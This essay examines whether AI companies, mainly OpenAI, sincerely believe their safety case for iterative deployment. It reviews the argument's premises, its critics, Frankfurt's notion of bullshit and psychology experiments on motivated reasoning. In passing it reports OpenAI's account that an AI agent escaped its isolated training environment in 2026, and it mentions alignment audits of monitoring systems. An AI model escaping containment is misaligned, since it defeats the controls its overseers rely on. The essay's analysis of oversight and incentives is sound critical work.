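# Do AI companies believe their own safety claims? Motivated reasoning, cynicism and the case for early release

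## The safety argument for early release and four ways a company can hold it

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing AI systems in successive steps and using the lessons of each release to make the next one safer. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has defended the practice since at least 2023 as the best way to introduce powerful AI. Its leaders have argued that building systems in private, testing them for a long time and releasing them late or not at all would be more dangerous. Releasing a model early also lets a company that sells access to it start to earn back what the model cost and learn what customers do with it. So the people who make the safety argument stand to gain if others accept it, and a listener may reasonably wonder whether they believe it and, if they do, what led them to believe it.

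### The argument, premise by premise

The main early statement is OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*, from 2023. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI glossed there as AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. OpenAI did not number its premises, but the reasoning comes to roughly this:

1. Real use reveals faults and dangers that laboratory tests miss.
2. People and institutions cope better with a series of modest changes than with one large one.
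3. If each system is only somewhat more capable than the last, mistakes will be small, and developers can correct them before the stakes rise.
4. Therefore releasing systems early, in steps, is safer than holding them back.

The first premise is that companies need to learn about safety from systems in use. In 2023, OpenAI's reasons were that things which look right in theory tend to go more strangely in practice, and that most expert predictions about AI had so far been wrong. It put the point more strongly in early 2025, in *How we think about safety and alignment*, which called safety a science that has to learn from deployed systems because theory alone will not predict every problem. A concrete case came in July 2026. OpenAI had let some of its staff use a model trained to work on long tasks, and they ran into new kinds of failure that its tests before deployment had not caught, according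 to *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The company paused access and built new tests based on those failures. This is good evidence that using a model reveals problems that tests miss, but weaker evidence for *release*, because the use took place inside the company.

On the second premise, OpenAI thought that a gradual transition gives people and policymakers time to understand the technology, lets the economy adjust, and leaves room for regulation. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, restated this in April 2026 in *Our principles* (2026), writing that society has to contend with each successive level of capability and that doing so "requires time". He also widened the idea. For example, as models get better at breaking into computers, he wants people to use them quickly to secure open-source software and critical infrastructure. This premise supports early release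 but not fast release. A company that released a much stronger model every few weeks would learn a great deal from its users but leave society very little time to adapt.

Most of the weight falls on the third premise, and OpenAI has been fairly open about that. In the 2025 statement the company contrasted two pictures of progress. In the discontinuous picture, AI goes from toy problems to changing the world in a single jump, so the only preparation available is practice, and developers should treat today's weak systems with far more caution than they seem to need. OpenAI gave this as its reason for at first withholding GPT-2, a language model of 2019. In the continuous picture, the first AGI is one more point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. Only in that second picture, OpenAI wrote, does deployment aid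 safety and not oppose it. (Miles Brundage, formerly the company's head of policy research, accused it of rewriting its own history here, as Fortune (2025) reported.)

The argument therefore depends on capabilities improving gradually. If they jump, lessons from the last model may not carry over to the next, and the first serious mistake may be too large to correct, even if everything OpenAI says about real use and gradual adaptation is true. In its 2023 statement, OpenAI wrote that an AGI able to speed up its own development could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that it expected the final stages of the transition to go fast even if the start was slow. On OpenAI's own view, then, the assumption of gradual progress is likely to get weaker as the systems get stronger.

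OpenAI has attached conditions to its case for early release. In 2023 it said it would significantly change its plans if the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment shifted. In 2025 it listed possible responses to such a shift, including restricting a model to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI had developed but not the AI itself. In April 2026 Altman added that iterative deployment was not the company's only safety strategy, and that he expected periods when developers would have to work with governments to solve serious problems before going further. He still counted iterative deployment among the most important things the company had figured out, and called the old worry about GPT-2 misplaced.

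In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a temporary slowdown in training. The company had just had a security incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and it had early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. It wrote that the risks of developing and testing models *internally* grow with their capabilities. This complicates the third premise, because if a model can do damage before anyone outside the company has used it, releasing models in small steps does not by itself keep mistakes small. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment.

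In the most recent statement, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (November 30, 2026), Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that it was imperative to keep building smarter AI but that there should be limits on how far superintelligence (AI more capable than people) may surpass humans. Under their proposal, as Constantin reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), developers would have to show that they had enough safeguards before passing each capability threshold. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first threshold should be or who would check. In 2023, developers were to learn which safeguards they needed largely by releasing models, but under this proposal they would need the safeguards first. The two ideas are compatible, since experience with earlier models can supply the evidence for the next step, but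 the claim that early release is safer now applies to fewer cases than it did.

### What the companies gain

The same policy brings in revenue, data, customers and capital. OpenAI's annualized revenue was $50 billion at the end of November 2026, about the same as two months earlier, according to Landymore's *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (2026), which cites reports that the disappointing debut of one model was largely to blame. A single launch can therefore affect a great deal of revenue. Use of the product also generates data. In a 2025 statement, OpenAI says it learns from real-world use how to make models "useful and safe", and the same data serves both aims. A company that holds back may lose customers to a rival. Investors also reward the leaders. Anthropic, founded by former OpenAI employees, raised $81.31 billion when it went public in November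 2026, at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $105b offering* (2026).

OpenAI itself has treated money as something that could lead to bad decisions about release. In 2023 it said that the cap it then had on shareholders' returns was partly a guard against the temptation to deploy something catastrophically dangerous. A headline in The Decoder, an AI news site, presented Altman's April principles as also serving to justify the company's business decisions. That may well be right, but it leaves open what Altman believes, and an argument can be correct even when the person making it profits from it.

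### One sentence, four states of mind

Suppose an executive at an AI company tells a journalist, "We release early because it is safer." At least four different things could be going on in her mind.

She may hold a well-founded belief. She has looked at the faults that users found and testers missed, and at how smoothly capabilities have grown, and she thinks this record supports early release. She owns shares in the company, but she would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence without them. If the next model turned out to be a much larger advance than earlier ones, her confidence would drop. She could still be wrong despite good evidence and honest reasoning, particularly about technology that does not exist yet.

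Or her belief may come from motivated reasoning, in which a wish or an interest steers a person towards a conclusion that she then sincerely believes. She read the case for early release hoping that it would hold up, and the case for delay looking for the flaw. She counts a fault discovered by users as proof that release teaches the company something, and a smooth release as proof that release is safe. This feels to her like weighing evidence, so asking her about it, or asking her to examine her own motives, is not much help. With the same evidence and nothing to gain, she would be less sure. Psychologists have produced this kind of effect in experiments, but no experiment can show what a particular executive would have believed if she had never held shares in the company.

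She may also have no view. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt described this state in *On Bullshit*, a 1986 essay that became a popular short book in 2005. Frankfurt argued that a liar has to keep track of what he believes is true, because he is trying to lead people away from it. A bullshitter picks his words to suit his purpose and does not care whether they describe things correctly. One of Frankfurt's examples is a Fourth of July orator who talks about the nation's divinely guided founders. The orator wants the audience to think of him as a patriot and is not trying to deceive anyone about American history.

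An executive who is indifferent to truth in this sense says "it is safer" because that is the company's line and journalists tend to accept it. If the line were "we release late because it is safer", she would say that just as easily. Her claim may be true, since on Frankfurt's account bullshit need not be false. But she misrepresents what she is doing, because she seems to be telling the journalist how things are when she is really managing an impression. Frankfurt also thought that bullshit is unavoidable when circumstances oblige people to talk about things they do not understand. A spokesperson who has to answer questions about the safety of machines that nobody has built yet is often in that position.

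Finally, she may be cynical. She thinks six more months of testing would be safer, or at least does not believe that early release is, but she makes the safety argument anyway because it calms regulators and helps with recruitment. This is cynical rationalization, the clearest case of bad faith, which here means saying what one does not believe, or hiding what one knows, in order to mislead. (Jean-Paul Sartre used the same phrase for a form of self-deception, which is nearly the reverse.) An executive who is convinced that early release is safer can also act in bad faith, for example by burying a test result that would alarm the public.

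Real cases will not always fit just one of the four. Belief comes in degrees, and someone who thinks it 60 per cent likely that early release is safer, but tells the press it is a fact, both believes the claim and exaggerates it. The executive's sentence also makes two assertions, that early release is safer and, through the word "because", that safety is the company's reason for doing it. The executive could have excellent grounds for the first while the second was false, if the company would have launched on the same day whatever the safety evidence. To find out whether safety is the reason, one would want to know what the company does when the evidence favours waiting.

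The word "rationalization" tends to obscure these distinctions because it has two meanings. Ernest Jones, a Welsh psychoanalyst, introduced it into psychology in 1908 for the reasons people invent when they do not recognise their real motive, so a person who rationalizes in that sense is sincere. In ordinary argument, the word often means a pretext that the speaker knows to be an excuse. A critic who calls iterative deployment "a rationalization for shipping products" could be explaining how somebody came to believe in it or accusing them of dishonesty, and the two claims need different evidence.

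The critic is also usually accusing a company, and people in the same company could hold all four attitudes. The statement of November 30 carries the names of Altman, Brockman and "OpenAI", and the last of these covers thousands of people. An engineer who watched the long-running model fail in July, after it had passed the tests, would have a well-founded belief in the first premise. A product manager whose bonus depends on the launch might have talked himself into the whole argument. A press officer might repeat the approved wording without asking whether it is true, and someone senior might privately think it is nonsense. One person can also hold different attitudes to different premises. Someone might have excellent evidence that real use reveals faults, but believe that progress will stay smooth mainly because the business plan requires it.

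## Which criticisms of the argument depend on bad faith

A critic can show that OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment is wrong without knowing what its executives privately think. Most of the serious criticism concerns the argument's premises and would be just as strong if everyone at the company were sincere. But the same critics often add a remark about motive, and readers can easily think that the criticism depends on that remark.

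### Criticisms that leave motive out

Part of Miles Brundage's complaint was that OpenAI had misstated why it was cautious with GPT-2. In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said it had been cautious because it then expected AGI to arrive in a single jump. According to *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025), Brundage, who took part in the discussions about that release, said that none of the caution rested on that expectation. He said that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in steps and shared lessons at each one, which is what it now calls iterative deployment.

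The 2019 record supports his account of how the release went. OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters (the numbers that a model adjusts in training) in February, larger ones in May and August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. In August, OpenAI said that findings from its research partners, or malicious use of the version it had just released, could still change its plans for the full model. One partner, Cornell University, ran a survey in which people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the next size down, and OpenAI wrote that the small difference made it more inclined to release the full model. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, found that extremists could adapt the model to write propaganda, though OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Other organisations had released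 larger models by then, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give future developers a test case.

OpenAI could reply that Brundage is talking about procedure, whereas its own point was about how much caution GPT-2 deserved. A company can release a model in careful steps and still be more careful than the model warrants. That reply is partly fair, but it does not explain why OpenAI attributed the caution to a belief in sudden progress, which is the part Brundage denied. The reply also relies on hindsight. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought the 2025 statement mostly very good, but pointed out that nobody in 2019 knew what GPT-2 would do. Releasing it in steps was a way to find out while OpenAI could still stop the release.

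Brundage's other charge matters more for decisions about future models. He felt that OpenAI was setting up a burden of proof under which people who worry are alarmists and only overwhelming evidence of imminent danger justifies holding a model back. When evidence is thin, whoever has to prove their case usually loses, so such a rule would settle most release decisions in advance. OpenAI can reply that it wrote in the same statement that the best time to act is before risks fully materialise. It also referred readers to its safety framework, a published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. If those criteria are firm, Brundage's worry is exaggerated. He also said that, if he still worked there, he would be asking what OpenAI hoped to achieve by "pooh-poohing caution". That question is about motive, and neither of his charges depends on the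 answer.

Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, challenged the assumption of gradual progress. He told Nolan that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models very often and changes little each time. He doubted that OpenAI could work that way, because some of its new systems might differ greatly from earlier ones.

OpenAI had already conceded part of this when its statement called lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for later ones. It also has a better answer: a developer can make a step smaller by limiting who uses the model and what it may do. OpenAI did this with the long-running model that had failed during internal use, restoring limited access only after adding safeguards. This answers Trager except where a model could do serious damage from inside the company. And in September, OpenAI's chief scientist wrote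 in *An Alien Mind* that the systems of the next few years will probably bring capability jumps at least as large as the recent ones (Pachocki, 2026).

Another criticism concerns the word "continuous". The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of superintelligence, published a reply by one of its authors, *A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*. Forecasters call progress continuous if each new observation falls on the trend predicted from past data, so continuous progress can still be extremely fast. Something that doubles every month stays on trend, and after a year it is 4,096 times as large. OpenAI itself wrote that the world after AGI will probably differ from today's more than today's differs from that of the 1500s, and that it expects the transformation to start within a few years. The MIRI author thought that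 being able to predict such a change does not make it safe.

OpenAI might defend the premise about small steps by saying that only neighbouring systems need to resemble each other, but this would weaken the premise about giving society time to adapt. In the doubling example, a developer who released a model every month would always be dealing with one twice as capable as the last, and could learn from each. OpenAI was aware of the problem in 2023, when it wrote that a slower transition would be easier to make safe, and that developers would probably need to coordinate to slow down at critical moments.

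Like Brundage, the MIRI author thought OpenAI had the burden of proof the wrong way round. OpenAI has no general solution to alignment, which is getting AI systems to do reliably what people intend. It hopes that more capable AI will help find one, but admitted in 2025 that this was "not yet proven". The author argued that a company which thinks its product might cause human extinction has to show that it won't. OpenAI's proposal of November 30, which puts safeguards before each new capability threshold, accepts much of this argument. The author also suspected that OpenAI was in a "PR corner", because it needed to have changed its mind about something to justify what it had already done. That may be true, but the point about "continuous" doesn't depend on it.

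Scott Alexander, an American essayist, made a broader case against OpenAI's 2023 statement in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He asked readers to imagine ExxonMobil publishing an excellent statement on climate change, in which the company promises to do everything environmentalists want as soon as climate change becomes a real threat, and to carry on as a normal oil company until then. Alexander's imagined reader considers that ExxonMobil may be lying, but also wonders whether profits would bias even an honest ExxonMobil into waiting for a final proof that never comes. The comparison therefore does not depend on the company being dishonest. Alexander found the promise more believable from OpenAI, because there are real arguments for an AI company to speed up now and be careful later.

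Alexander still rejected them. His main objection was that even harmless chatbots "burn timeline", meaning that the research behind them shortens the time left to prepare for dangerous AI. Forecasters on Metaculus had moved their estimate for the arrival of superintelligence from around 2043 to 2031. He thought the revision was probably too large, but on those figures, researchers had eight years instead of twenty to learn how to control AI. If OpenAI wanted a gradual transition, he wrote, it would release one model, then wait until society had adapted and researchers had learned what they could before releasing another. Instead, ChatGPT came out in November 2022, Microsoft's Bing chatbot followed in February with OpenAI's help, and GPT-4 was due within months.

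OpenAI had not answered this in any detail, so Alexander worked out what its people might say. If careful developers are two years ahead of careless ones, they can use up that lead now, when researchers have only weak chatbots to study, or save it until just before dangerous systems arrive, when researchers would learn far more from two years of study. So they should go fast now and slow down later. He also considered that if researchers hold back today, easy improvements in algorithms will pile up undiscovered, and an AI slightly smarter than people might find them all at once and become vastly smarter. If researchers found those improvements now, later progress would have to wait for bigger computers, which take time to build and are hard to hide. Finally, faster progress might bring forward some frightening but limited accident, and give governments longer to respond before anything worse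 happened.

These are serious arguments, and Alexander doubted them mainly because of what had happened so far. No lead had lasted; Google, Facebook and Anthropic had comparable language models within months of OpenAI's. The alignment researchers he talked to already had all the work they could handle with existing systems. The plan also relied on companies becoming cautious later, when their technology would be most lucrative.

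There is now some evidence on that last point. According to Constantin, OpenAI says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an AI agent escaped from its isolated training environment, and that the pause came "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called for a "speed limit" on AI development, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*. So companies do sometimes slow down as the stakes rise, which is more than Alexander expected. But Anthropic's delay is a matter of weeks, while the forecast that worried him had moved by twelve years. Pachocki has also written that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much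 longer, which, on speed at least, is close to Alexander's view three years earlier.

### Criticisms that rest on motive

Other critics focus on motive. Gary Marcus, a psychologist and longtime critic of the AI industry, told Nolan that the 2025 statement felt like "marketing" and was an excuse to release models without first testing them properly in isolation. Marcus could be right that OpenAI doesn't test its models enough even if everyone there believes it does. But calling the statement an excuse implies that safety is not the real reason for releasing early, and to support that he would need evidence about what people at the company think.

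Oren Etzioni, former head of the Allen Institute for AI, was more tentative. In April 2025, after OpenAI gave deception risk lower priority in its safety framework, he told Fortune (2025) that one had to wonder whether the company was simply chasing revenue. An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI told the same reporters that persuasion and manipulation are hard to test for before release and that OpenAI could deal with them through its terms of use. The change fits both Etzioni's suspicion and this innocent explanation, so we can't tell from it which is right.

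Another weakness of this kind of suspicion is that it can explain almost any decision. When OpenAI held back GPT-2 in 2019, some AI researchers dismissed the decision as a publicity stunt (MIT Technology Review, 2019). When OpenAI defended early release six years later, Marcus called that marketing. Both charges may have been correct, but if withholding a model and releasing one both count as signs of a commercial motive, neither decision is much evidence of it. Alexander quoted an even more cynical idea from the writer Brian Chau, that OpenAI's warnings about its own technology are advertising, because a company that might build something capable of taking over the world sounds exciting. Alexander was not sure whether this was too cynical, and he kept it separate from his argument about lost preparation time, which does not depend on it.

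### When an interested source matters

The genetic fallacy is rejecting a claim because of where it came from. An example is "OpenAI profits from early release, so early release is not safer." The profit may explain why OpenAI would make the claim whether or not it was true, but it doesn't affect whether laboratory tests miss faults. Many drugs work even though the companies that make them profit when doctors prescribe them.

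A speaker's interest does matter when listeners have to take the speaker's word. Samuel Johnson compared testimony to an arrow from a longbow, whose force depends on the archer, and argument to an arrow from a crossbow, which hits just as hard if a child shoots it. The case for early release relies on both. Anyone can consider whether societies cope better with gradual change, but the claim that real use reveals faults that tests miss depends much more on evidence inside the companies. In an account of its early experience with GPT-3 and other models, OpenAI wrote that deployment had taught it far more about safety and misuse than research alone could have. That is plausible, and OpenAI did say that misuse often took different forms from the ones it had feared most. But an outsider cannot easily check what the company's research would have found without the release, or compare the lessons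 with the harm the release caused.

How much to discount such testimony depends on how often the speaker would say the same thing if it were false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a new model is safe to release. Suppose also that the company would declare 95 out of 100 safe models safe, along with 80 out of 100 unsafe ones. By Bayes' rule, the company's declaration should raise the reader's estimate only to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or about 54 per cent. If an independent tester would also pass 95 out of 100 safe models but only 20 out of 100 unsafe ones, the same declaration from the tester should raise the estimate to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83 per cent.

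The figures are invented, but the calculation doesn't depend on sincerity. A liar and an honest optimist who would each pass the same 80 out of 100 unsafe models provide the same evidence. The rule also makes the company more credible when it says something inconvenient. On the same figures, the company would call 20 out of 100 unsafe models unsafe but only 5 out of 100 safe ones, so a warning should raise the probability of danger from 50 to 80 per cent. By that logic, Pachocki's remark that no lab has solved alignment well enough deserves more weight than a reassurance from the same person would, unless Chau is right that warnings are good for business too.

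Outsiders have less need to rely on anyone's word if they can see the evidence themselves. OpenAI said in 2023 that independent audits before release were important. In November 2026, according to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) began evaluating the alignment of its models, its safeguards and its monitoring systems. The arrangement includes discussions with employees and rules about conflicts of interest and publication. How much it helps will depend on what the assessors are allowed to see and whether they can publish findings the company dislikes.

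### Five conclusions a critic may want

Critics of early release do not all want to prove the same thing, and some conclusions require much more evidence than others.

| Conclusion | What the critic has to show | Does it require insincerity? |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is unsound | A premise is false, or the conclusion does not follow | No |
| The company's word deserves little weight | The company would probably say the same if it were false, and outsiders cannot check | No |
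| Self-regulation is unreliable | Commercial or competitive pressure can bend decisions, and nobody outside can correct them | No |
| The company deceives | Someone said what they did not believe, or hid what they knew, in order to mislead | Always |
| Individuals are to blame | They did or risked harm, and knew it or culpably failed to find out | No, though it makes the blame worse |

OpenAI's leaders more or less accept the third conclusion. In *Built for broad benefit*, Altman and Pachocki (2026) wrote that the incentives of commercial and national competition are "hard to escape", and gave this as a reason for shared safety standards. Pachocki later suggested that outside auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce such standards. A critic can therefore argue for regulation by quoting OpenAI's chief executive and chief scientist, without saying anything about their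 honesty.

Deception is harder to establish. Brundage's evidence suggests that OpenAI's 2025 account of GPT-2 was wrong, but people misremember, and whoever drafted the account may not have been at the company in 2019. Before calling it deception, we would want something like an email showing that the writer knew it was wrong. Someone who is indifferent to truth, in Frankfurt's sense, is harder to classify, because she does not disbelieve what she says but pretends to care whether it is true. That pretense is insincere, though less so than lying about a test result.

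A sincere person can still be to blame. In a classic example from 1877, the English mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who doubts that an old ship full of emigrants is safe, talks himself out of his doubts, and watches it sail with a clear conscience. The ship sinks. Clifford held him guilty of the deaths because his evidence gave him no right to believe the ship was safe, and added that he would have been just as guilty if it had arrived safely. The law distinguishes more finely between intention, recklessness and negligence, but the basic idea is the same. An executive who avoids asking for test results because she would rather not know them may be to blame for what follows, even if she sincerely thinks the model is safe. She probably is not to blame if she asked, got a competent answer and was unlucky.

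### The costs of suspicion and of trust

An unproven accusation of bad faith can be unfair to the people it names, and it is often bad tactics. The company can reply, perhaps truthfully, that its staff care deeply about safety, and never answer Trager's point about large jumps in capability. Sincere employees, who are in a good position to act on criticism, may stop listening. The accusation also suggests the wrong remedy, which is to replace a few liars, when honest successors under the same pressures may make the same decisions. And if critics treat every admission as public relations, companies have less reason to make useful ones like OpenAI's July account of what its tests had missed.

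Always presuming good faith also has risks. Alexander was writing a few months after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had published many statements about doing good while the company was committing fraud. Alexander wished he had been more ready to suspect a company that claims to be saving the world and is full of nice people who say the right things. He thought such people might be lying, or might just be less clever than they think. Someone who rules out lying will not ask for internal documents, which have mattered a great deal in other industries, as with ExxonMobil's research on climate change.

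Misplaced trust is probably the worse mistake if the models are as dangerous as the companies say, because a ruined reputation is easier to repair than a catastrophe. That justifies demanding evidence, but not accusing anyone. Auditors examine the accounts of companies that nobody suspects of fraud, and they catch honest errors as well as theft. A regulator can likewise request every test result before a release without judging the chief executive's character. A journalist who wants to write that the chief executive lied, however, needs to know what he believed at the time.

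## How a financial interest changes what a person believes

Psychologists usually follow the explanation of motivated reasoning in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), which draws on several decades of experiments. On this account, a wish changes a belief indirectly, by affecting which reasons a person finds and how closely she examines them. She then believes whatever those reasons seem to support.

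### How a wish gets into the reasoning

A person thinking through a question may want the right answer, whatever it is, or she may want a particular answer. Even when she wants a particular answer, she still tries to be rational. She looks for a justification that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and if she can't find one she often has to accept the unwelcome conclusion.

The bias starts with which memories come to mind. Kunda and two colleagues led some people to see introversion as desirable and others to see extraversion that way, then asked them to recall their own past behaviour. Those led to value introversion recalled more examples of introverted behaviour, and recalled them sooner. They needn't have invented any, since almost everyone has been shy at some times and talkative at others. Similarly, a manager who wants to release a model may find it easier to remember the launches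 that went well.

People also set a higher standard of proof for evidence they dislike. In another of Kunda's experiments, from 1987, people read an article that linked caffeine to a disease in women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found the article less convincing than women who consumed little. Among men, who weren't at risk, heavy and light consumers were about equally convinced. The difference among women disappeared when the article described the disease as minor. The women who doubted the article probably thought they were just reading it carefully. Kunda called this an "illusion of objectivity", a phrase borrowed from two other psychologists. People don't notice that they are using only part of what they know, or that they might have justified the opposite conclusion if they had wanted it to be true.

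Kunda concluded that people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits". In a 1959 experiment, Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith got people to tell someone else that a boring task had been exciting and fun. On a scale from −5 to 5, these people later rated the task at 1.35, against −0.45 for people who had not had to praise it. Their opinion of the task was higher, but still well short of what they had said. In a later study, people who wrote in favour of a law limiting free speech became less opposed to it but still opposed it.

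If that is right, a financial interest should distort an executive's belief that progress will be gradual more than the belief that real use exposes faults, because there are respectable reasons for either view of progress. Vague wording also makes it easier to believe what one wants. People are more likely to rate themselves above average on an ambiguous trait, such as sensitivity, than on a clear one, and the tendency shrinks when a researcher defines the trait. "Safe enough to release" is very ambiguous until somebody specifies what would count as unsafe.

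### The motorcycle case

The best-known experiments on how self-interest affects belief use a lawsuit. In *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (1995), Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues gave pairs of people 27 pages of testimony from a real Texas case, in which a motorcyclist sued a car driver for $100,000. One person played the motorcyclist and the other the driver. Each guessed how much the judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000 of the actual award of $30,560. They then had half an hour to agree on a settlement. Each $10,000 in the case was worth $1 of real money, and both sides lost $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a deal.

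Some pairs learned their roles before they read the testimony, and 28 per cent of them failed to settle. Among the pairs who learned their roles only after reading it, 6 per cent failed to settle.

Bluffing can't easily explain that gap, because everyone had a side by the time they negotiated and so had the same reasons to exaggerate. The pairs differed only in whether they knew their sides when they read the evidence. Autor (2006) explains the idea behind the design in a set of lecture notes, *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, saying that it is easier to process information in a biased way than to change an unbiased estimate once you have made it. The bonus is another reason to think the guesses were sincere, since a plaintiff who inflated hers would have been less likely to win it, although a dollar is a weak deterrent.

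*Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997), a follow-up using the same case, tested a remedy. The researchers assigned roles to 98 MBA students before they read the file, and asked half of the pairs to list the weaknesses in their own side's case. Without the list, plaintiffs predicted an award $21,783 higher than defendants did, on average, and 35 per cent of pairs failed to settle. With it, the gap fell to $4,676 and the failure rate to 4 per cent. In earlier work, two of the researchers had told people about the bias, and that made no difference. These people expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think themselves immune. This fits Kunda's account fairly well, because listing weaknesses restores evidence that a selective search leaves out, which a warning about bias does not do.

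The effect on negotiations may be much smaller than the original figures suggest. *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining* (Hippel and Hoeppner, 2019) repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. People again settled less often when they knew their roles before reading, but by a much smaller margin, and a Bayesian analysis favoured the hypothesis of no effect. The paper still calls the replication successful, partly because the way people weighed the legal arguments accounted for the whole difference. That seems generous, because a result in the same direction is weak support when the data fit "no effect" better than they fit the original finding.

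The evidence for a shift in *predictions* looks stronger. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2019) used a classroom exercise at two leading American law schools. In it, 391 students argued or judged a mock Supreme Court case about insider trading, and a random procedure decided who represented which side. Over half of those who argued for the government then predicted that it would win, against fewer than a fifth of those who argued for the defendant. The gap was 30 percentage points, give or take 11. Most of the students had been in their roles for 40 minutes or less. Nobody paid them for accuracy, so the evidence that they were sincere is that the survey was anonymous and they had nothing to gain by pretending.

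Spamann also reminded some students that they were no longer advocates and should answer as a "neutral, sober observer". Their gap was 26 points, compared with 31 among similar students who saw no reminder. That difference could easily be chance, but the group was too small to rule out a useful effect.

### Estimates that nobody else would see

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) reports a stricter test, in which people took sides in public and were then paid to be accurate in private. In a laboratory, 112 people in groups of four negotiated the sale of a company. Each group had a buyer, a seller, and an agent advising each of them, and all four read the same information. The agents first gave valuations that both sides could see. Each agent then wrote a second valuation that only the experimenter would see. For this one, the agents were told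 to be as impartial as possible and offered a $3 bonus for coming within $3 million of the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors, which was $14 million.

The sellers' agents privately valued the company at $17.6 million on average and the buyers' agents at $9.8 million. Both averages fell outside the range that earned the bonus. An agent who thought the company was worth $14 million had a financial reason to write that figure, and the client would never see it. So the agents probably believed their numbers, or something close to them. They knew that their role had influenced them, but they badly underestimated how much. The sellers' agents estimated that it had raised their valuations by about $0.9 million, and the buyers' agents estimated that it had lowered theirs by about $0.1 million. Together, these estimates account for only about $1 million of the nearly $8 million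 gap between the two groups.

How the agents were paid made no significant difference to their private estimates. Some received a flat $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some hoped that the client would reward them with future business. All three groups leaned towards their client. Pay did affect their public reports. Agents hoping for future business were less likely to endorse the client's own valuation unchanged, but the changes they suggested were mostly in the client's favour. Moore and colleagues concluded that financial incentives influenced public reports more than private beliefs, and that answering to someone with a known preference mattered more than the fee. In a third experiment, another 112 people all received flat fees, and the two sides' private estimates were $16.5 million and $11.3 million.

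The missing effect of pay is weak evidence that pay doesn't matter, because the second experiment had only 56 agents, nine or ten for each combination of role and payment, and the sums were tiny. But pay may also have less effect than one would expect. Festinger and Carlsmith paid some people $1 to praise a boring task and others $20, and it was those who got $1 who changed their minds. The larger fee gave people an obvious explanation for what they had said, so they had no need to believe it. By the same reasoning, a lobbyist on a retainer may be under less pressure to believe his own case than a founder who thinks of the company as a mission. This is speculative, but it is a reason to doubt that we can judge how biased people are from the size of their shareholdings.

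Moore and colleagues also tested professionals, giving 139 auditors from one of the Big Four accounting firms five difficult accounting problems. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 per cent of the time, compared with 21 per cent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The effect was modest, and the difference in the auditors' own valuations was not statistically significant. But the setting strongly discouraged bias. The consent form was headed "Auditor independence and bias", the auditors had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after a conviction for obstructing justice, and no real client was putting pressure on them. In earlier work on why auditors had failed, *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (2006), Moore, Tetlock and colleagues used the term "moral seduction" for the way professionals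 become compromised without noticing it.

### Getting ready to persuade

Much of an AI executive's job is persuading investors, regulators, journalists, and engineers who have offers from elsewhere. The biologist Robert Trivers proposed that people deceive themselves so as to deceive others better, since someone who believes what she says won't show signs of lying. Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested this in *Deception and self-deception*. People took an intelligence test, and half of them then learned that they could earn money by convincing others, face to face, that they had done well. Before any meetings, the researchers privately measured how confident each person was of having one of the two best scores in a randomly chosen group. Those who expected to persuade others were more confident than those who did not.

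The case for sincerity rests on how confidence was measured. Each person named the probability *P* at which she would be equally happy to win a prize with probability *P* or to win it if she was in the top two. In the usual version, a computer then draws a number at random. If the number is higher than *P*, she gets a lottery with that chance of winning. If it is lower, she wins only if she was in the top two. Her best strategy is to name her true confidence. If that is 50 per cent but she says 60, then whenever the computer draws a number between 50 and 60, she bets on her own score when the lottery would have been better.

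Doing so reduces her chance of the prize only slightly. Saying 60 instead of 50 lowers it by half a percentage point, averaged over every number the computer might draw. So the payment alone would not deter someone who enjoyed boasting. A better reason to trust the answers is that boasting had no purpose at this stage, since the people she was going to persuade would not see the number. The two groups also took the same test and differed only in what they expected to do next.

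In a separate experiment by Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020), participants also overestimated their performance more when they expected to have to persuade others. When they could find out how they had done, they searched in ways that were more likely to bring good news. The added confidence made them more persuasive.

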